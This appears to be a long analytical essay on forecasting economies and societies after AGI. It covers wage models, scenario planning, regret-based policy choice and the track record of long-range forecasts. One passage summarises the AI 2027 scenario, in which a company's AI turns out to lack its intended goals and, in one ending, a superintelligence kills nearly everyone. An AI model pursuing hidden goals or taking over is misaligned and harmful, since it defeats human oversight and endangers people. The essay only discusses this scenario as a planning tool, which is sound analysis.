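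Hanson expected most ems (emulated human brains) to crowd into a few very dense cities because of the limit set by the speed of light. A typical em in his account runs about a thousand times faster than a human. People hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second in conversation, so an em at that speed would notice anything longer than a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time. Since a signal has to go there and back, two such ems would have to live within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay.

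Hanson based his growth forecast partly on history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or so under modern industry. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and about 67 times faster in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson settled on roughly a month. He also expected a jump because factories today can make more machines but not more workers, whereas an em economy could make both.

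Critics have objected that Hanson was wrong to base his analysis on brain emulation. He expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI because most of the AI researchers he asked said their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that rate, other kinds of AI would need two to four centuries. This reply is much less convincing now that companies build increasingly general AI by training it on data, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

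Others doubted that ems would remain human enough for social science to apply to them. Scott Alexander pointed out in a 2016 review that an employer who could remove an em's distractions, or its wish for a life outside work, would have a cheaper worker. Hanson replied that a brain is a tangle of old and poorly understood parts, so early engineers could make only small adjustments. He also expected the age of ems to last only a year or two. But a typical em would experience that time as one or two thousand years, which seems long enough for some ems to learn how to edit minds.

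Governments might also forbid copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson accepted that strong regulation could keep wages up but thought it would have to cover the whole world. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, so a single city that allowed copying could soon outgrow every country that banned it. His colleague Bryan Caplan expected people to pick docile ems and treat them as slaves. If he is right, the em world would be even grimmer than Hanson imagined, but the argument about wages would hardly change, because a slave's upkeep costs as much as a free worker's.

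Hanson was modest about his analysis, expecting it to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the situations that might arise if his main assumptions held. His derivations differ in how much they depend on ems. The argument about wages depends on workers being cheap to copy, and the argument about cities depends on fast minds talking to one another, so both could apply to AGI of any design. His claims about family life and religion depend on minds being like ours. The forecast of monthly doubling is less secure than the arguments about wages and cities because it extends a pattern of only two previous jumps.

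### Tasks, machines and the wage

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh analyse wages without assuming any particular kind of machine. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, people can do every task, and machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises exponentially as computing improves.

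Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines of all kinds) and *L* the amount of labour. While workers are scarce, they do only the tasks that machines cannot. Each automated task then gets K/a units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − a) units of labour. The tasks are complements, so more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another, just as more flour cannot make up for missing yeast. Workers therefore earn more than machines as long as

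K/a > L/(1 − a).

If this condition fails, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them take tasks that machines can also do, and every worker then earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. This happens once machines can do 91 per cent of tasks if there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, or 99 per cent if there are a hundred.

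Before that point, the wage in the version that Korinek and Suh simulate is

w = (Y × (1 − a)/L)² / A,

where *Y* is total output and *A* is the general level of technology. Automation raises *Y*, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do. It also reduces 1 − a, the share of tasks that need a person. The first effect is stronger at the start and the second is stronger near the end. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour and very strong complementarity, the wage climbs almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. It then falls by about 85 per cent before they can do 91 per cent. Workers in that economy might take decades of rising pay as evidence that automation was good for them, and they would have no warning from the wage itself.

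These examples hold capital fixed. In reality people would build more machines as machines became more useful, and that would make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their numbers, capital eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, workers stay scarce only when that share is below 18 per cent. Otherwise the tasks that need people disappear faster than capital can grow.

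| Share of the remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None: the wage falls to what a machine earns and stays there |

Wages grow fastest when the rate of automation is 9 per cent. Below that rate, faster automation helps workers because there is spare capital to use on newly automated tasks. Above it, faster automation hurts them. Korinek concludes from this in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall even if machines never learn to do everything.

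All of this assumes that some tasks will always be too complex for machines. If there is a hardest task that humans can do, machines will eventually be able to do it, and from then on the wage equals what a machine earns, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated two such cases, based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in 2023 that AGI might be five to twenty years away. When full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, and when it takes five, they collapse after about three. With their numbers, the final wage is nearly two-thirds lower than the starting wage, while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year.

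A fourth simulation combines the two assumptions. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover after about nine years, when enough capital has accumulated.

### Which assumption does the work

The most important assumption is therefore about whether human work has a limit. Korinek and Suh suggest that it may, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Trammell and Korinek add that inventing new jobs would not remove the limit, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too. A society may still refuse to automate some tasks that machines could do. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of such "nostalgic jobs". If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing after AGI. But the limit would then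 depend on law and taste, which are much harder to predict than the computing power of a brain.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that accounts for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after twenty-five, even though some tasks always need people. When they instead assume that machines speed up research, wages may still fall to what a machine earns, but better technology raises that amount, so workers gain as well.

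They also ask what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the twenty-year case, the government would not need to intervene until year fourteen. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have brought.

Trammell and Korinek looked for results that hold across many such models. They found that once capital can replace labour easily enough in production, growth speeds up dramatically and workers' share of income falls towards zero. If a fixed resource such as land earns 5 per cent of income and machines can provide every other input, output in the long run grows twenty times as fast as technology (the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05). With today's capital share of about a third and a fixed number of workers, output grows only one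 and a half times as fast as technology.

The effects of automating research alone are less certain. One widely used estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 26 per cent. If the extra output funds 26 per cent more automated research, technology rises by a further 8 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking until the process dies out. For growth to explode, each round of gains would have to be larger than the one before. Trammell and Korinek think this may be true of research on computer chips, where returns seem to have been much higher, unless the chip industry owed its progress to discoveries made elsewhere.

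Wages could rise or fall after AGI, because the average wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker. If the share fell from 60 per cent to 6 per cent while output per worker rose twentyfold, wages would double. If output per worker rose only fivefold, they would halve. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, wages rise rapidly when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people and nothing else is scarce, but fall towards zero when machines are perfect substitutes and land is limited.

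They also found a weakness in the wage collapse of Korinek and Suh (Korinek worked on both papers). Past data show only the combined effect of how productive workers are and how much weight their work has in production. Two versions of the model can therefore fit all the data from before full automation and still disagree about what a worker will earn after it. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use, tripling both numbers leaves the model's account of the past unchanged but makes the final wage nine times higher, which would turn a fall of two-thirds into a large rise.

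Some cruxes recur across models. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the outcome again depends on whether production still needs human thought. If it does, the shortage of human thought limits how much AI can raise growth, and any rise in inequality eventually fades. If it doesn't, growth speeds up and physical capital becomes the bottleneck.

Even forecasts for the next few years vary widely with their assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran one model under three assumptions about how AI will develop. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI in the mildest case and 32 per cent higher in the most extreme. They assign no probabilities to these cases, and they stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances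 in robotics. The method therefore does not yet cover the later years that most interest people asking about life after AGI.

### Whether a conditional answer is an answer

Defenders of this work think that a conditional forecast is a common kind of knowledge. An engineer can know that a bridge will fail under a load of 60 tonnes without knowing whether any lorry that heavy will ever cross it. Similarly, Korinek and Suh have shown that some beliefs conflict. Someone who expects machines to do every task as cheaply as people, and market wages to stay far above the cost of a machine, has to explain why the machine's cost would not cap wages, and might not have known this before the analysis.

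The models also help people decide what to monitor. A finance ministry that accepts the model would track how fast machines are taking over the remaining tasks and how fast the capital stock is growing, and would not be reassured by rising pay. Some conclusions depend much less on the models' assumptions than others. Labour's share of income falls in nearly all the models in which machines can replace people throughout production, whereas wages may rise, fall or stay flat.

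Critics answer that nobody has tested an economy with AGI the way engineers have tested steel. They also think that conditional predictions often depend on the very thing we don't know. For example, if wages rise when human work has no limit and collapse when it has one, someone who doesn't know whether it has a limit has learned nothing about which way wages will go. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) calls the paths that economists have derived for output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Ruan also complains that models which judge a society by consumption or survival leave out much of what would make life there good, such as health, relationships and meaning.

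The critics are right that a conditional forecast is not enough to work out what to expect. That also requires a probability that the condition will hold, which the models do not provide. Someone who thinks full automation is 70 per cent likely, and that it would have an 80 per cent chance of lowering wages, must put the chance of both at 56 per cent. The 70 per cent would be a judgement about technology, while the 80 per cent would depend largely on a choice between versions of the model that fit the past equally well.

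Such a person has still learned something, however. Before reading Korinek and Suh, she might have thought that the future of wages depended on whether AI was "good for workers", a question that nobody can investigate. Now she can ask how complex human tasks are, how quickly people can build machines, and which jobs people would refuse to give to a machine at any price. Economists can already study the last two. How much these questions help her depends on whether their answers stay the same as AGI approaches. Korinek and Suh point out that demand for human judges may be very different once machines have been fairer than humans for twenty years.

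## Planning with scenarios instead of predictions

Turning a conditional forecast into an expectation requires the probability that the condition will hold. Scenario planners try to do without that probability. They describe several futures, ask how a decision would turn out in each, and look for decisions that nobody would badly regret in any of them.

### Kahn at RAND and Wack at Shell

Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what the survivors might face. He wrote them because generals had to prepare for a kind of war that had never happened, and nobody had any data on it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, repeat the story that he took the word "scenario" from the nearby Hollywood studios when they switched to "screenplay".

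Kahn later wrote *The Next 200 Years* (1976) to reassure readers who feared that economic growth would soon run into natural limits. He combined figures with descriptions supposedly written by people living in the future, and argued that everyone on Earth could eventually have an adequate standard of living. Lempert and colleagues call this an existence proof. Such an account can make a good outcome look possible, but it can't show how likely that outcome is, and Kahn left out many other possible paths.

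Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, made scenarios useful to managers in the early 1970s. He later wrote that his first attempts had failed because they only set out uncertainties the managers already knew about, such as whether the oil price would be high or low. He then began to separate what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He explained that if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood is sure to reach the cities downstream within days. He thought a sharp rise in the oil price was similar, because the main exporting countries had less and less reason to keep pumping more oil for money they couldn't spend. Shell's managers had heard this argument before the price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

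Wack's method therefore depends on constraints like those from physics and economics. A planner who knew nothing about exporters' incentives could have written just as many scenarios, but would have had no reason to take the price rise more seriously than the rest.

Lempert and colleagues also report that Shell responded more nimbly than it otherwise would have when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, because its managers had already thought about that possibility. Their source is Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario work and later sold scenario planning as a consultant, so he knew the company well but was hardly neutral. A company that keeps several different scenarios will also often find in hindsight that one of them resembled what happened.

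### Building a scenario matrix

In the version of scenario planning Schwartz popularised, a group starts with a decision it has to make. It lists the outside forces that could affect the result and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. Those that rank highest on both become the axes of a matrix. The group then turns each cell into a story, checks that the story is consistent, and gives it a memorable name. Finally, it tests its options against every story and picks out early signs that would show which one was coming true.

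Suppose a finance ministry is deciding how to fund state pensions after AGI. It might choose two uncertainties: whether production will still need some human work, and whether many people or only a few will own the machines.

| | Many people own the machines | A few people own the machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Some work still needs people** | Most households live on wages and dividends | Most households live on wages, beside a very rich minority |
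| **Machines can do all the work** | Most households live on dividends | Most households live on state transfers or charity |

A pension funded by wage contributions could survive in the top row but would probably fail in the bottom row. The ministry can learn this without deciding which row is more likely. It can also see that a tax on machine owners would be harder to pass in the cells where those owners are few and very rich, since they may have enough influence to stop it.

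In the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity, Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, proposed a much larger matrix. He wanted people to gather every available scenario for the Singularity, including those in which it never happens, and find the assumptions on which they differ. Each axis would be a question, and the differing assumptions would be its possible answers. An empty cell would represent a kind of future that nobody had yet worked out. Porter also wanted computer models that would add technologies such as mind uploading to the usual figures for population, economy and environment, though he admitted that bad assumptions would produce bad results.

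Porter's matrix would soon become unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no questions already give 1,024 cells. A group could discard the many contradictory ones, but it could hardly write stories for all the others. Vinge replied that three or four scenarios with a few wild cards are often more powerful, though he found Porter's approach attractive for a subject this strange.

Vinge used scenarios to look for early signs of the Singularity. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had never come, and suggested that large software systems might have kept failing however fast the hardware became. If the Singularity was coming, he expected engineers to start building large systems by methods closer to biology than to traditional engineering, and unemployment caused by technology to persist. These scenarios help people judge whether the Singularity is approaching, but they are not much help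 in working out what would follow it.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to plan under deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are, or how good each would be. In conventional decision analysis, people first make predictions and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Lempert and colleagues object that nobody knows the probabilities of the events that will matter most in the distant future. They add that when several parties must agree, each will tend to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

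They propose starting from the policies and looking for futures in which those policies fail. Their method, robust decision making, works roughly as follows.

1. Analysts and the people affected list the policies available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the standards by which different groups would judge the results, and the possible relationships among these things.
2. A computer uses the lists to generate anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each one pairs a guess about how the world works with a policy.
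3. The analysts study maps of the results and propose a policy that seems to do reasonably well almost everywhere, by everyone's standards.
4. The computer searches for plausible futures in which that policy does badly.
5. The analysts revise the policy, often by adding a rule for changing course later, and repeat the search.
6. They describe the failures that they could not remove, so that people can decide whether to accept the risk.

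Lempert and colleagues applied this method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with a group of RAND experts standing in for the people affected. They found no fixed policy that did well across all the futures. They then tested policies that set an environmental target and adjusted the effort needed to reach it. A strict target did badly in futures where it was too expensive to meet, so they added a "safety valve" that relaxed it when costs rose too far. The model was simple and the participants were substitutes, so the exercise is better evidence that the method can be carried out than that this environmental policy was right. But it suggests that a government facing AGI should look for both policies and rules about when to revise them.

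### An example with regret

Planners often measure robustness by regret. The regret of a government's policy in a given future is the best payoff any available policy would have earned in that future, minus the payoff of the government's policy.

In this invented example, a government chooses among three policies. It can change nothing, introduce insurance that replaces part of people's lost income, or rebuild the tax system to rely on capital instead of wages. Each cell gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

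| Policy | Wages hold | Wages collapse | AGI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 (0) | 0 (9) | 10 (0) | 9 |
| Income insurance | 7 (3) | 7 (2) | 6 (4) | 4 |
| Tax system rebuilt on capital | 3 (7) | 9 (0) | 2 (8) | 8 |

Insurance is close to the best policy in each of the three futures, though it is the best in none of them. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret will therefore choose insurance, and it can do this without estimating how likely each future is.

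Using probabilities would often lead to the same choice. Let *p* be the chance that wages collapse, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected payoffs are then 10 − 10*p* for no change, 6.5 + 0.5*p* for insurance and 2.5 + 6.5*p* for the new tax system. Insurance has the highest expected payoff whenever *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3. Two ministers who put the chance of collapse at 40 per cent and 60 per cent should therefore both support insurance, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

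Outside that range, ignoring the probabilities lowers the expected payoff. If wages have only a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, changing nothing has an expected payoff of 9 and insurance has one of 6.55. A government that chose insurance would give up more than a quarter of the expected payoff to avoid a large regret that would probably never occur.

Regret also has the drawback that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes that the state should buy all the machines, with payoffs of 0, 16 and 0. The best payoff available after a wage collapse rises from 9 to 16, so the largest regret for insurance becomes 9, while the largest regret for the new tax system stays at 8. The government should now prefer the tax system to insurance, although neither has changed and the new proposal, with a largest regret of 10, would not be chosen itself. A lobbyist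 could therefore change the result by adding options to the list.

Somebody still has to choose the payoffs. People who think unemployment is bad mainly because it takes away income will give insurance a higher score than people who think work gives life its meaning. With robust decision making, analysts can repeat the calculation using each group's scores, which shows where the groups disagree but does not settle who is right.

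### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI in their RAND review, which language models largely drafted. They want officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than pick a date and plan around it. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The planners prepare because such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to deal with unprepared.

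They recommend first funding things that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Officials should state which timeline such a policy assumes and set triggers for reconsidering it. For example, anyone who had planned for a late arrival should reconsider if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

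But they warn against treating these triggers as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The warning is sensible, but a trigger that only starts a discussion may achieve as little as those milestones did.

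Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think that security measures should follow demonstrated abilities, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before any company sells it. Help for workers can follow observed changes in jobs and wages if governments have already built the systems to deliver it, which takes years. Falling wages may still be a poor trigger, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for a long time before they collapse.

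The advice mostly concerns when AGI will arrive and how quickly its abilities will grow. A government planning for society after AGI would also need to watch things such as how much of its revenue comes from wages and how many households own shares in the machines. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

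### AI 2027 and the single story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single, very detailed story rather than a set of millions of computer-generated scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. It follows an invented American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In October 2027 the company finds evidence that its most capable system does not have the goals it was meant to have, and the story splits into two endings, depending on whether the company keeps using that system. In one, the company keeps using it to stay ahead of China, and the resulting superintelligence eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe before building superintelligence, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

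Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote about one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They discarded several drafts and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues admitted that predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 was impossible, like predicting a third world war. But they thought the attempt worthwhile for the same reason that armed forces rehearse a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. A writer describing October 2027 has to decide which official learns what and whether she can do anything about it, and can't just say that "governments will respond". Specific claims also let critics say exactly where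 they disagree, and let everyone check the story against events, as the team has since begun to do.

They did not treat the story as certain. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the crucial advances, but that they would more likely than not come later. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 he had moved his estimate to about 2030.

A detailed scenario can follow only a few actors. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics who expect slower change, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project names the AI companies, the government and the military as the most important users of AI in its scenario. That focus may be right for a story about who gains control of superintelligence, but it leaves much less room for courts, trade unions, pension funds and most of the world's countries, which would matter a great deal to ordinary life afterwards.

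### Why detail persuades

Every detail a writer adds to a story makes it less likely to be entirely true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Readers often feel that a more detailed story is more likely, because the details help them imagine how one event would lead to the next.

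Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than a break in relations with or without an invasion.

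A scenario planner can answer that nobody offers the story as a forecast, and that a plan rarely depends on every detail. Suppose a proposal for income insurance depends on only three of the ten steps. If each of those has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is about 51 per cent. Wages might also collapse for a different reason, and the insurance would then be useful even if the whole story was wrong. So planners should say which details their advice depends on. *AI 2027* is harder to plan with than a simple matrix, because readers have to work out for themselves whether a recommendation would still hold if, say, China were three years behind instead of a few months.

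The answer is less convincing about how people read. Few readers of a gripping story multiply the probabilities of its events, even if the author has clearly told them that it is only one possibility. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer stories centred on one dramatic event to stories in which small changes slowly add up. Readers would therefore tend to prefer a story about a robot rebellion to one about governments gradually needing their citizens' work less, even if the second is more likely.

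### The futures that nobody included

Any small set of scenarios will leave out most of what could happen, and the omissions are not always accidental. In 1999 a United Nations panel produced 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Lempert and colleagues note that none was deeply unpleasant, because the governments involved had to agree on the report. A government that commissions scenarios for life after AGI may be just as reluctant to publish one in which it has become a dictatorship.

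Leaving one future off the list can change the advice, even if the calculation is correct. The insurance in the earlier example might rely on contributions from wages. It would work if wages collapsed for a few years and recovered, but the fund would run out of money if they never recovered. Suppose that in a fourth future, where wages never recover, no change and insurance both have a payoff of 0 and the new tax system has a payoff of 9. The largest regret for insurance rises from 4 to 9, so the tax system, whose largest regret is still 8, becomes the best choice.

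Lempert and colleagues answer this objection by using many scenarios. They hope that a large and varied enough set will include something close enough to what happens to be useful for designing policy. This works well when the surprise is an unexpected combination of familiar quantities, such as fast growth with little new investment. It helps much less with outcomes that nobody has thought of, which are the basis of DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness. If every scenario comes from a model with wages, prices and taxes, even a million scenarios will not include a society that has replaced those things. Lempert and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every surprise.

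However, an incomplete set of scenarios can still reveal a policy's weaknesses. A planner needs only one example to show that a policy would fail in some plausible future, and the futures she has missed wouldn't change that. But she can't show that the policy is robust without knowing that she hasn't missed anything important. So scenario planners have much better grounds for saying "this pension scheme would fail if wages collapsed" than for saying "this scheme would survive whatever AGI brings".

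### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is little evidence on whether scenario exercises lead to better decisions. The consequences of a long-range plan may take decades to appear, and a company cannot observe what would have happened if it had planned differently. Researchers have mostly measured how scenarios change people's judgements.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts on freight transport judged long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. After a single scenario, experts changed their opinion of an investment according to how it fared in that scenario. Experts who worked with several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments. This gives some support for planning with several scenarios, but it doesn't show that the flexible investments turned out better. It is also a reason to be wary of using only one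 scenario, since an expert who has read only one may judge every policy by how it would do in that future.

Other studies have had mixed results on whether scenarios make people appropriately cautious. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that management students who built scenarios gave wider ranges when estimating uncertain quantities. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who considered detailed scenarios for a country's future judged too many of them likely, so that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The most open-minded experts, who were otherwise his better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

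An organisation may also run a good scenario exercise and then ignore the results. Lempert and colleagues complain that scenario exercises usually stand apart from ordinary decision-making, and that the literature covers how to write scenarios much better than how to choose a policy afterwards. They think robust decision making fills that gap. But their 2003 case for it rested on argument and a demonstration, and didn't compare organisations that had used the method with organisations that hadn't.

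Exercises can also give people shared terms for debating policy, a benefit that is even harder to measure. As apartheid was ending, a group of South Africans produced four scenarios with flight-themed names, including "Ostrich" for a government that refused to face reality and "Icarus" for one that rose quickly on promises it could not keep. People who had never read the scenarios could use the names to argue about policy. Lempert and colleagues report that the exercise has been credited with giving South Africans a common language, though nobody can say how differently the transition would have gone without it.

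### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a way to prepare that relies less on imagining particular futures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They recommend policies that people with very different values can accept and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind the policies proved wrong.

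They call their strategy resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. A government acts before the harm occurs to reduce the damage it will do. They group the policies under four headings.

| Kind of policy | Examples | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical expertise in government, research on risks, transparency rules | Whatever happens with AI |
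| Direct protection | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, protection for whistleblowers | Whatever happens with AI |
| Spreading power over AI | Openly released models, competition, several regulators | If AI is a normal technology; it might make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call everything in the first three rows "no regret" policies, meaning that people will be glad to have them whatever happens. This is weaker than having zero regret in the earlier calculation, where the income insurance had some regret in all three futures because another policy would have done better in each. Resilience also costs money that could have been spent elsewhere, and the argument for it is that this cost is small compared with the damage it might prevent.

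In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of computer security as evidence. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded mainly by paying researchers to report flaws, improving software and repairing it faster, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that governments have invested far too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while a ban may need only one decision. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

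The example of computer security is encouraging for attacks that resemble earlier ones, but it is less relevant to a permanent change in how people earn a living. Under one definition that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, a resilient system keeps essentially the same function and structure after a shock. If machines can do every job, a government might do better to preserve what the labour market used to provide, such as income and bargaining power, than to preserve the labour market itself. Officials can't choose between these aims without thinking about what a post-AGI society would be like, so resilience reduces the need for scenarios but does not remove it.

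Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately limit how far ahead they look. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about electricity or computers. Because they do not expect sudden leaps in AI, they think people can prepare better for later stages once the next stage has arrived.

The AI Futures Project objects that people regularly regret waiting in this way. It cites climate change, public debt and antibiotic resistance as problems that would have been easier to deal with decades earlier. It also recalls that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed a global pandemic as too speculative to worry about because the argument for one relied on unproven assumptions. These examples are one-sided, as the group partly admits by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But they support Alexander's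 point against Cowen that uncertainty is no reason to relax. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that much, since they want governments to build defences before the harm occurs.

The hardest question is in the last row of the table: whether to release powerful models openly. This is a case of complex cluelessness, with plausible reasons on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for competition rules, which a parliament can amend, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Every available choice here does badly in some plausible future, so a government has to judge, at least roughly, which future is more likely.

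## How well long-range forecasts have done

A government that has to judge which future is more likely will want to know how well people can forecast decades ahead. Those who argue over whether long-range forecasting works tend to pick examples that suit their side, either predictions that now look prescient or embarrassing failures. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to establish a track record to replace these anecdotes, but mostly failed to do so.

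### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser learned little when he investigated long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for studies that had assessed large collections of such forecasts, and considered scoring some himself but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort. He then paid the researchers behind one of the more transparent studies to do a new one.

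Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody can say whether the forecaster would have counted it as one. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms run for absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, with "large" and "significant" left undefined.

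Even when a forecast is precise, the grader has to choose whether to measure its error against the final level or against the change. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong by less than 3 per cent. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overstated the rise by nearly a quarter.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed to be 50 per cent sure and badly if she claimed 90. Muehlhauser could not tell hard questions from easy ones, because there was seldom anything to compare the forecasts with, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could find, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises had ever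 gone back to check them. One large study did conclude that long-term technology forecasts were worse than random guesses, but he was not convinced by its model of a random guess.

The forecasts he could score are all about quantities that somebody was already measuring, such as world population, the fuel efficiency of American cars or the share of German women in work. He could not score the one about corporate farms, which concerns who owns things and who works for whom. Most claims about post-AGI society are of that kind.

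Subject matter affects accuracy too. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked a panel to judge the list, and Muehlhauser (2016) examined the results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about four-fifths had in computing and communications, fields with a steady trend to extrapolate.

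### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

The best evidence about forecasts over decades comes from Philip Tetlock. His book on expert judgement gave many people the idea that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. Muehlhauser found that the book reported a smaller decline in accuracy than he had assumed. It also had almost no results for longer periods, because those forecasts had not yet come due.

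Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored some long-range forecasts that had come due by 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. His 1997 questions also covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the forecasters had specialised in nuclear weapons or strategy, and nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were highly educated generalists.

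Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance, she scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts.

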